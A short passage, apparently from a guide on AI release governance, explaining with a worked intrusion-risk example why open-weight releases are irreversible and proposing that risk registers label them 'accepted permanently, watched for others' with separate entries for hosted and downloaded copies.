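The developer of an open-weight model has to judge the risk over the model's whole life before it publishes the weights, because it cannot withdraw them afterwards. Suppose a developer accepts a risk of 0.3 intrusions a year and the true figure turns out to be 3. If the model is hosted, and the provider discovers the error and withdraws the model after three months, there will have been about 0.75 intrusions on average. If the model is open-weight and people go on using it at the same rate for five years, the average total is 15.

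After release, "accepted permanently, watched for others" would be a more accurate status than "monitored open". It can be appropriate for a small model that could not carry out an intrusion even after determined fine-tuning. For a model near the danger level, whoever signs off can see from the wording that the decision is final.

Some models need both statuses. If a company publishes a model's weights and also runs the model for paying customers, it can keep a monitored-open entry for its own service, but it needs a separate entry for the downloaded copies.
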